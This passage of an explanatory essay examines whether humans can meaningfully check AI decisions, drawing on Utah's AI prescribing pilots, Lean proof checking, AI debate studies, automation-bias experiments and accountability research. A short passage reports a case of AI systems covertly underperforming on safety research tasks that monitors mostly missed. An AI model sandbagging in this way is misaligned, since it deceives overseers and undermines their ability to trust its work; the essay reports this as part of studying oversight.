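Once the doctors only check samples, they may take a while to notice a problem. If an error occurs in 1% of prescriptions, a random sample of 50 has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of containing at least one. With a fresh sample every week, the chance reaches 87% after four weeks. If 50 is a tenth of the week's prescriptions, about 20 patients will have received a wrong prescription by then. An error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions would take about 14 weeks to have an even chance of appearing in a sample.

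All of this assumes that the cases are independent, that later patients resemble earlier ones, that the system doesn't change, and that doctors recognise every error they see. The last assumption matters most. If the doctors caught a third of the dangerous prescriptions, as the loan reviewer does with wrongful freezes, 100 clean cases would show only that the rate is below 9%, and 500 that it is below 1.8%. A second doctor helps if the two tend to miss different errors, but much less if the same confident recommendation misleads them both.

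If Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient, much of this evidence would no longer apply. Han would therefore require new authorisation whenever the model, the way agents work together or the saved evidence changes materially.

A clean run is also different from agreement. Nolla claims that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier cases, which suggests up to four disagreements in the first 100 patients. The state's benchmark would allow five. With five disagreements in 100, the true disagreement rate could be from about 2% to 11%. This is not an error rate, because two good doctors may choose different acne creams, and the estimate is too imprecise to show much about safety.

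### Who answers for prescriptions nobody reads

At every stage, a doctor is the official prescriber, and the prescription goes out under that doctor's licence. If the system issues 500 prescriptions a week and doctors review a sample of 50, each of the other 450 carries the name of a doctor who has not looked at it. This looks like a new form of the accountability gap, though a prescriber who helped to write the treatment rules could at least explain the rules.

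Utah has put most of the burden on the company, Nolla. The state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the system and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. Nolla must also carry malpractice insurance for AI or self-insure. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state cannot waive federal law, and asks whether the system needed review by the Food and Drug Administration as a medical device.

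People disagreed about the first stage in Utah's earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a doctor still approved every renewal. That is a good reason to think patients were safe at the time, provided the doctors were really checking, but it doesn't settle whether the state should move to the next stage.

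The state later tightened the rule for advancing. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 renewals in total, which might have included only a few for any one drug. Now it needs 250 for each group of medications. With no errors in 250 cases, the upper limit on a group's error rate would be about 1.2%. After a group advances, doctors check about 10% of its renewals at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

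### Whether an agent has earned its autonomy

Many AI researchers and companies now support some form of staged delegation. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents accepts that people cannot approve every step of a long task, and recommends that they decide at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Developers and deployers can relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default."

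An agent with an excellent record would earn more autonomy under the Singapore approach even if nobody could reconstruct its individual decisions, whereas Han's standard would hold it back because that evidence is missing. The lender has reason to apply both, because the record shows how often the agent is right, and the saved evidence lets the lender answer a borrower who asks about a particular freeze.

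Evidence that an agent is reliable also has to come from real checking. The loan reviewer approves about 298 of 300 proposals, and this 99.3% agreement rate is above Utah's 95% benchmark. Yet the reviewer misses two-thirds of the errors, and someone who approved everything unread would agree with the agent 100% of the time. If the lender used these approvals to decide when to give the agent more freedom, it would do so soonest where the reviewer was most tired.

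Bengio and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They report that Anthropic and Perplexity describe approval fatigue, in which people get used to confirmation prompts and stop reading them. They also cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt agents more often. Those users may be focusing on the actions that matter most, but interruptions show only the problems they noticed.

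To avoid rewarding careless approval, the lender could base the agent's promotion on a test like the one described earlier, in which experienced loan officers work out the right decisions on a sample of old accounts. Comparing the agent's decisions with theirs would give much better evidence of its reliability than a year of hurried approvals.

### Making the output checkable

An organisation can also delegate more by asking for output in a form that is easier to check. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About 45% of them, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, as the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

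Lean is a formal language for mathematics. An AI model writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows logically from the previous ones. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails, so readers don't have to trust the model that wrote it. A computer may take minutes to check a proof that would take an expert weeks.

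The checker establishes that the formal theorem follows from the definitions and any assumptions. People still have to decide whether that theorem is the one the paper claims to prove, because the checker catches a sign error in the middle of a proof but not one in the statement. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is prime, because no such number exists to contradict it. Other mismatches are harder to spot. For example, Lean by default treats 3 − 5 as 0 when it works with natural numbers, so a statement about differences may not mean what a reader expects.

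This still leaves much less to check. A mathematician who signs off on a 100-page proof may have to read only the theorem, the definitions it depends on and the list of assumptions. This shortcut wasn't available for the other 397 or so papers. If a proper review took 20 hours per paper, reviewing them all would take nearly 8,000 hours of expert time.

Lending has no equivalent of a complete proof, but the lender could make parts of a decision checkable. For example, it could forbid freezes on accounts where the borrower tried to pay in the last 30 days. The agent would have to list the account's payment attempts, and ordinary software could quickly compare the list with the bank's records. That check would have stopped the freeze on the borrower whose transfers failed after she changed banks. The lender could not use it to decide whether 30 days is the right limit or whether freezing accounts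 is fair to people in arrears.

### Making signers show that they understand

A theorem can be correct even if none of its listed authors understands it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 partly for this reason. Its programme committee observed in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the new rules, each author may submit at most five papers, submissions appear publicly under their authors' names, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

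The cap works like a limit on the loan reviewer's daily files, because someone with five papers can give each more attention than someone with fifty. But the total has risen, from about 800 submissions at each of the previous two conferences to 1,665 on the public list for 2027 as of November 2026. There might have been more without the cap, but reviewers still have about twice as much to read.

A video is harder to fake than a signature, because the author has to explain the main idea in public and take responsibility for the explanation. But an author can rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and viewers can't interrupt with a question, so live questioning would be a better test. At the lender, a senior loan officer could pick three of the day's approvals and spend five minutes on each, asking the reviewer to justify it. A reviewer who had skimmed the files would soon struggle.

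A confident author can explain a flawed proof very well, so a good video doesn't establish that the proof is correct. The proof checker tests that, and the video adds some evidence that a person can say what the result means and defend it.

### AI systems that help people check

Few decisions come with a formal proof, so researchers have also tried using AI to help people evaluate AI output. A system can criticise a proposed answer, or two systems can argue for opposing answers while a person judges. The researchers hope that confirming a flaw the AI has identified is easier for people than finding it themselves.

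Some experiments support this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked human judges questions about stories they had not read. Two language models that had the text argued for different answers and could support them with verified quotations. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. They depended on the debaters for information, much as a reviewer with 96 seconds depends on the agent for most of what they know about a file.

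The gains are smaller on disputed questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 by either following a debate between two AI advisers or talking to one. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall, but judges were still right only about 70% of the time. People who began with sceptical views gained less than those with mainstream ones. In the 2026 study of computer-using agents described earlier, a better display of the agent's work made people faster and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. So the type of help seems to matter a great deal, and people's confidence is a poor measure of how well it works.

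This kind of help could save the lender a lot of time. Suppose a second AI system flags 80% of the agent's wrong proposals and 5% of the good ones. On a typical day it would flag about five of the six wrong proposals and 15 good ones. The reviewer could spend ten minutes on each of those 20 files in under three and a half hours, and would stop more than twice as many errors as by skimming all 300.

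That calculation fails if the helper shares the agent's errors. If both systems misread half of the difficult files in the same way, and the helper flags 80% of the remaining errors, it would find only two or three of the six, about as many as the tired reviewer. The lender would also trust the unflagged files more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

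Buying the helper from a different developer may therefore not be enough. The lender should test it on the agent's own past mistakes, because errors that people invent for a test may not be ones that both systems overlook. A monitor can also miss work that a system does badly without disclosing it. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* describes a case, reported by OpenAI in November 2026, in which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed such work.

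Someone also has to check the helper. Bengio and colleagues warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which may make it hard for the people in charge to verify the oversight. A helper is easiest to trust when it gives the reviewer something to look up, such as the date of a rejected payment. If it reports only that a file looks fine, the reviewer must take two outputs on trust instead of one.

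### Benefits that are hard to verify

Limits on delegation can do harm when an AI system is good but hard to check. Utah's officials and Nolla both present the pilot as a way to reach people who face long waits or would otherwise get no care. On the difficult simulated cases in Microsoft's study, its diagnostic system was right in 47 more cases out of every hundred than doctors working with reference materials. If that advantage held in real hospitals, a hospital that refused to use the system until its staff could verify each diagnosis would misdiagnose many more patients for the sake of clearer records.

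This objection is strongest against Han's version, which could hold back an accurate system only because nobody can reconstruct its decisions. Most patients would rather have a correct diagnosis without a complete log than a wrong diagnosis with one. Organisations also let people make decisions that nobody could reconstruct. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts want AI prescribers to meet rigorous standards comparable to those for human doctors (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Comparable standards would not require a perfect record of every judgement, since doctors don't provide one.

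Supporters of the limits can reply by asking how anyone knows that the outcomes are good. If a careful comparison of patients treated with and without the system shows this, the organisation has verified the benefit and can delegate more without checking each case. Without such a comparison, the benefit remains unverified. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit.

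That reply works well where results appear quickly, but the Doctronic pilot shows a difficulty. The state had scheduled most measures of benefit for later stages, so its caution protected patients but also delayed the evidence for treating more of them. Measuring benefits from the first stage would have required few extra resources.

Delegating only what can be checked works less well where results take years, as with some cancer treatments. Patients could die while an organisation waits for proof, so a strict rule seems wrong there. The organisation could instead give the AI limited authority while collecting the evidence, and withdraw that authority if the evidence doesn't arrive. US regulators already do something similar with some drugs for serious diseases. They approve these drugs on early signs of benefit and can take them off the market if later trials don't confirm it.

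## Whether the person who signs can be made able to check

If the lender cut its quota from 300 files a day to 48, the reviewer would have ten minutes for each file. People who want to equip reviewers to check decisions expect this to stop most of the wrongful freezes. Those who want to move the checking elsewhere doubt it, because they think people defer to a machine even when they have the time and training to catch its mistakes.

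Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have given doctors wrong AI advice and measured how often they followed it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two standards for judging such results. Oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI system together do better than the system alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone.

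### An AI system that stopped working

In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. Just over a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and fewer than a quarter were experienced physicians. The researchers told all the participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy without telling them. The system was correct on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

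The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Accepting every recommendation would have given 90% in the first block and zero in the last. The participants therefore corrected more than half of the system's errors when it was always wrong, but when it was right 90% of the time, they rejected enough correct advice to do worse than the system alone.

They also did worse than unaided people once the system's performance declined. The researchers measured unaided accuracy by having half of the participants classify each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation. It stayed roughly level throughout, so the recordings had not become noticeably harder. In each of the last three blocks, accuracy with the AI system was lower than unaided accuracy.

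Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants volunteered that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants' confidence in their own judgment had dropped measurably by the third block, but their trust in the system did not do so until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the system, and that the 96% figure may have encouraged this. A loan reviewer who has seen a vendor's accuracy figures might react the same way.

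Real systems rarely go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and doctors usually know more about a patient than one heart sound reveals. In the last block, the researchers also paired each recording with a picture of a different recording as an extra warning sign, so we can't separate the effects of the bad advice and the mismatch in that block. But the participants worked in a quiet room and could replay each recording as often as they liked, so their conditions were easier than those of most real oversight.

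### Labels that the outcomes contradicted

Seeing how decisions turn out might help people notice that a system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with doctors recruited online. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, decided whether to give each an experimental drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

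The 105 doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. They gave it 69.5 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones.

The labels helped produce the evidence that seemed to confirm them. At those treatment rates, an average doctor would see about 19 recoveries among the 30 "high" patients and 14 among the 30 "low" ones, only because more of the "high" patients got the drug. To find the error, the doctor had to compare recovery rates among treated patients, which were the same in both groups.

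In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors still gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the "low" group, when the correct answer was zero. A typical doctor left only six or seven "high" patients untreated, too few for a reliable comparison. But doctors also overrated the drug in the "low" group, where a typical doctor treated about 11 patients and left about 19 untreated.

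Vinas and colleagues relied on participants' own reports that they were doctors and gave them no medical history to work with. They also did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI system, so the doctors may reasonably have assumed that someone had. A doctor who had read that the labels were experimental might have paid more attention to the outcomes. The loan reviewer would have less chance to learn from outcomes than these doctors had, because the lender never learns whether a reminder would have worked as well as a freeze.

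### Training and experience

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 20 hours of training did not protect doctors from this bias. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Forty-four physicians then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

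The physicians who saw advice with errors planted in three cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who saw unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from those three cases, scores on them were about 28 points lower on average.

The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may be the benefit that good advice gave the other group rather than harm from the bad advice. Either way, the physicians often failed to recognise errors, even though they could ignore the AI and had more time per case than a proper review of a loan file takes.

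Experience seems to help more than a short course. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced radiologists both gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in about 20% of cases, and even the most experienced in only about 46%. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier work, concluded that both experts and novices become complacent and that simple practice can't overcome this.

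The most encouraging result for experts comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *Nature Medicine* published the paper in August 2026 under a different title. In the 2025 version, 623 members of the public judged whether skin marks were melanomas or harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians tried to name skin diseases from photographs. Both groups worked with and without an AI system that was right in roughly four-fifths of cases. Some participants also saw a written explanation from a language model.

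When the AI was right, written explanations raised the public's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, they lowered it by 21.1 points. The AI gave ten right answers for every two wrong ones, so the public's accuracy rose by about 7.7 points overall. If the two effects stayed the same size, any system that was right less than 61% of the time would make people less accurate. A highly accurate system would therefore help most people who defer to it, but an approver who always defers can't catch the few errors they are there to stop.

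Wrong advice had hardly any effect on the physicians' final answers. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, and medical students given the same task did rely on the AI more. But the task was very hard. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change. In the heart-sound experiment, people who could do the task reasonably well unaided had many more correct answers that it could change. The physician result is good evidence that AI advice helped these physicians, but weaker evidence that they could tell when it was wrong.

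Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access met one of Schlicker and colleagues' standards by doing no worse than those without it, but fell far short of the other. Sánchez also cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

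### Judging before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they can rely on the AI's answer. The simplest version requires them to commit to their own answer first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for AI agents, and it should prevent anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their judgment towards it.

Judging first did not help in the heart-sound experiment. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first. Guessing between the two possible answers would achieve about 50%. Accuracy varied so much among the 24 people in each group that a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. This is strong evidence against a large benefit in that block, but only weak evidence that judging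 first does harm.

Other studies seem to favour judging first. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people from Spain decided whether defendants were guilty, and an AI system gave them wrong assessments either before or after they made their own judgment. The wrong assessments harmed their judgments more when they came first. In Xu and colleagues' study, seeing the AI's answer first increased the share of "deferential" participants. The share rose by 19 percentage points among physicians who saw written explanations. The increase among the public averaged about 8 points and was not statistically significant.

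In the 2025 version of the *Nature Medicine* study, final accuracy did not differ in either group by whether people judged before or after seeing the AI's answer. The heart-sound experiment also found no measurable gain in accuracy from judging first. Some accounts of the *Nature Medicine* study still stress the order. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, says the order mattered almost as much as who was evaluating the AI's answer. MIT's account, Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, suggests that it might be more effective to make users offer a hypothesis before they see the AI's suggestion.

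The apparent conflict comes partly from how Xu and colleagues measured deference. They counted a physician as deferential if the AI was also right on every case the physician got right. Each physician saw only two or three cases that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each case right would miss both of two such cases 78% of the time, and so be counted as deferential. The measure therefore mixes deference with lack of skill, although the comparison between orders is still informative because the researchers assigned the order at random.

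The procedures also differed. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw the AI's answer first gave their own answer, then reconsidered each case with the AI's answer hidden. Ordinary workplaces rarely provide this second chance to think independently, and it may have reduced the disadvantage of seeing the AI first. In the heart-sound experiment, people who judged first could still change their answer after seeing the advice, and they evidently gave up correct answers.

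One possible reason is that disagreeing with a supposedly accurate system feels like evidence of one's own failure. In experiments outside medicine, di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026, *Sensemaking and AI*) found that people whose own way of understanding a task had just failed were more likely to accept an AI suggestion blindly. Some of them focused on explaining why the suggestion might be right and ignored other clues. If reviewers disregard their first judgment once the AI disagrees, making them write it down may achieve little.

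The way people decide can also change without affecting their accuracy scores. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared two designs in an experiment with 290 people. One recommended an answer, and the other helped people weigh hypotheses for themselves. Performance was identical, but people who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding.

Two reviewers can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose an experiment contains 100 wrong recommendations and 100 good ones. One reviewer rejects 60 of the wrong ones and 10 of the good ones, while another rejects 50 of the wrong ones and none of the good ones. Both are right 75% of the time. The lender receives 294 good proposals and six wrong ones a day. The first reviewer would stop between three and four errors a day and block about 29 good proposals, while the second would stop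 three errors and block no good proposals. If an experiment reports only accuracy, the lender can't tell which kind of reviewer a new procedure will produce.

Judging first may still be worth doing because, as Schlicker and colleagues note, it could help preserve diagnostic skill, although it takes longer. The experiments on order were too short to test the effect on skill.

### Telling people where to look

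Specific warnings have produced better results than general training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), the group behind the Pakistani trial, tested a warning system in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each evaluated six cases with access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

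The researchers produced the case-by-case ratings by averaging those of three other language models. So the trial shows that physicians can make good use of an outside check, but not that they became better at finding errors by themselves. The physicians received the general accuracy figure and the specific warnings together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. If all three models missed an error, the physician would see a reassuring rating beside bad advice. This is a real possibility, because Kim and colleagues found that different models' errors are correlated.

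A simpler warning also worked to some extent in hiring. *Check the box!* describes an experiment in which people used an AI-based system to choose between job applicants. Participants warned about possible system errors checked the information more intensively and rated their own decisions as better. Telling people they were responsible for the decision did not have this effect. If loan reviewing works the same way, the lender would gain more from giving its reviewer a list of the agent's recent mistakes than from stating in the job description that the reviewer has final responsibility.

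### Whether having to answer makes people check

That result counts against the hope that accountability alone will produce careful checking. But telling people they are responsible is a weak form of accountability. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires that they expect someone to question them.

People can fail to check even when checking takes only a glance. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report on NASA-funded research, 80 students did a simulated flying task. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond to gauges and map positions. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and on average the students followed nearly four of them. It also failed to announce six events. Aided students missed an average of 2.4 of these, compared with 0.2 for unaided students. The aid was still useful overall,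 since aided students responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events and unaided students to 84.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Most of them still did what it told them, even though they had the information they needed.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability could reduce such errors in a similar task. Students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they had to answer for other parts of the job, such as speed. The loan reviewer's manager mostly asks about the queue, so the reviewer's accountability may not help either.

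*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* also reports the effect, in a simulated combat task. Fifty-two students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors unless they were held accountable.

Professionals may respond differently from students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in a flight simulator, but this did not significantly change the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had held them accountable, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and those pilots may have been more careful people to begin with.

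A study of auditors and salespeople that did not involve AI found something similar. According to INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000), making people accountable slightly reduced the salespeople's tendency to distort information but had no effect on the auditors. The auditors distorted information much less to begin with and seemed to act as if someone was always holding them accountable. If experienced approvers already expect to be questioned, adding another person who might question them could make little difference.

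There is also a limit to what more effort can achieve. A dissertation summarised in *1993 Outstanding ABO Dissertation* argued that accountability makes people try harder but doesn't change what they know. In its tests, accountability eliminated MBA students' tendency to give too much weight to the latest information, which extra care can correct. Accountability did not help students or auditors set aside what they already knew when they needed to, a difficulty called the curse of knowledge. The loan reviewer who feels accountable may look harder for a payment credited to the wrong month, but more effort won't reveal a guess about gender that isn't in the file.

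#### Answering for the process or the outcome

The reviewer's manager could ask, "Was this freeze wrong?" or "How did you check it?" Psychologists call these outcome accountability and process accountability. In an influential 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they must answer to someone well informed who cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision. It also helps if they don't know what that person wants to hear, because people who know tend to give the expected answer. At the lender, the reviewer knows that the manager wants a short queue.

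Outcome accountability has a further problem if the organisation punishes some errors more than others. Suppose the manager treats wrongly rejecting the agent's advice as three times as bad as wrongly following it. A reviewer who wants to minimise blame should then reject the advice only when at least 75% sure that it is wrong, compared with 50% if the penalties were equal. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy report in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* that ethicists have worried that officials who fear punishment for departing from an algorithm may rely on it too much.

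Asking about the process avoids penalising the reviewer for bad luck and gives a reason to look at the records. But a reviewer with 96 seconds per file would give a poor account of nearly every decision. An honest manager would then have to discuss the quota, though a less honest one might add a checklist that the reviewer could complete without checking anything. So process accountability probably works best once the reviewer has enough time to follow the process.

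The older experiments on accountability and automation used simple aids, not language models that write persuasive reasons. Newer work is in progress. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026) registers an experiment, due to finish in December 2027, on how accountability for an AI forecasting tool's errors affects people's reliance on the tool. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat set out a test of whether people are less biased in using algorithmic advice when they know beforehand that they will have to justify their decisions. Faas and colleagues' drone experiment measured feelings of responsibility, not checking, so it does not answer this question.

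### Agencies, courts and clinics

Records from real workplaces are more mixed than the experimental results. The Allegheny County evaluation that Green cites is some of the best evidence in favour of approvers. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that a technical fault had caused the county's tool to show wrong risk scores for some reports of child maltreatment. Call screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know that anyone would later study the fault, so they were not performing for researchers.

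The screeners also had information of their own, including what the caller had said and the family's history, which may explain their success. A loan reviewer who spoke to borrowers would be in a similar position. One who sees only the agent's proposal and the file it was based on is less likely to notice that the agent has missed something.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail decisions in a large American city. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. This suggests that an organisation might get better checking by choosing its approvers through a test than by training everyone. An average catch rate can also hide a few people who are very good at checking.

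How well people check may depend on whose case they are reviewing. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments with 605 to 1,345 participants each. Participants overrode algorithmic advice that other evidence contradicted, but they were more willing to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. If loan reviewers behave this way, they may catch errors less often for the borrowers the agent is already most likely to treat unfairly.

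The largest trial in a working service is Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, which assigned nearly 106,000 women either to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every image. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, without a significant rise in cancers that surfaced between screenings, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Radiologists with AI therefore did at least as well as radiologists without it. The trial did not test the AI system alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the system, and it didn't measure how often they caught its mistakes.

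Those benefits don't guarantee that approvers will keep their skills. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they used AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. This fits Bainbridge's argument about lost practice, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

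Public agencies might see a similar decline in vigilance. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that AI tools that give direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, and that these people were then worse at detecting even obvious errors. He argues that agencies should test whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system. His essay doesn't give the size of the effect, so it is hard to judge how much a caseworker's ability to detect errors would decline in a year.

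### What would settle the question

The evidence so far suggests that a short course or a reminder of responsibility is unlikely to make the loan reviewer able to check the AI's work. Much less is known about what would happen if the lender gave experienced reviewers ten minutes per file, access to the borrower and regular feedback, because hardly any experiment has combined these. The Allegheny screeners, whose working conditions came closest to this, did fairly well.

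A better study would run for months in a real workplace, so that reviewers had time to become bored, tired or too trusting. The lender could randomly assign reviewers to 96 seconds or ten minutes per file. Within each group, it could make some reviewers record their own view first, and tell some that a senior loan officer would question them about a few decisions. *The extended hollowed mind* recommends measuring how often people correct deliberately planted errors and how much effort they put into checking, while varying the stakes and their accountability.

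The lender would also have to count the good proposals that reviewers reject, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends for tests of how people use AI. A procedure that made the reviewer catch one more error a day but reject an extra 5% of the good proposals would block about 15 good proposals for each extra error caught.

The study wouldn't have to be very large. If more time raised the catch rate from 33% to 50%, about 130 planted errors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided the results were independent. Some reviewers are much better than others, so the results wouldn't be entirely independent, and the lender would need more errors or would have to test each reviewer under both conditions. A software company could run a similar study by planting faults in AI-written changes and removing, before release, any that engineers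 miss.

It would also help to include two comparison groups, one in which reviewers decide without AI and one in which the agent's proposals go through without review, at least on old accounts where a mistake can't hurt anyone. Both of Schlicker and colleagues' standards require these comparisons, and many existing studies lack at least one.

If reviewers with ten minutes caught five of the day's six errors and rejected few good proposals, the lender would have a strong case for hiring six or seven of them. If they still caught only two, no realistic number of reviewers would make the signatures a meaningful check. The results will probably vary by type of error. Reviewers might catch nearly every misread payment date but almost none of the cases where the agent misjudged a borrower's risk, so the study should report each type separately.

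## Whether organisations and outside evaluators can do the checking

If the lender gave its reviewers ten minutes a file and they still caught only two of the day's six errors, it would have to give the checking to someone else, such as its own risk team, an outside auditor or a regulator. This would help only if the new checker could find errors that the reviewers miss.

Organisations can clearly detect some errors that a reviewer would miss. Suppose an update makes the agent more suspicious of borrowers who have recently changed banks, and their share of its proposals rises from 4% to 6%. The reviewer would see about 18 such files a day instead of 12, and would probably not notice. Someone who counted these files over four weeks would find 360 instead of the expected 240. Chance alone would rarely move that total by more than 30.

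The count wouldn't show whether the extra proposals were wrong. To find that out, someone has to examine the files or wait for the outcomes, and may need information that only the developer has. Regulators and auditors have run into both problems in banking, aviation and hiring.

### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In 2004 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, published rules known as Basel II. These let banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default, and the estimates helped determine how much capital each bank needed. Supervisors had to approve the models first and then check that they stayed accurate.

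Banks had a reason to give low estimates of default rates. Under Basel II's illustrative figures for corporate loans, a bank that expected 2% of its borrowers to default each year needed about €9.2 million of capital per €100 million lent. If it expected 1%, it needed only €7.4 million.

A supervisor could inspect the model, the data and the staff and still be unable to tell which figure was right. Suppose the bank had 200 such loans and reported a default rate of 1%. It would expect four defaults a year if the true rate were 2%, but it would have about a one in seven chance of four or more even if the true rate were 1%. Borrowers also tend to default together in a recession, which makes a single bank's results even less informative.

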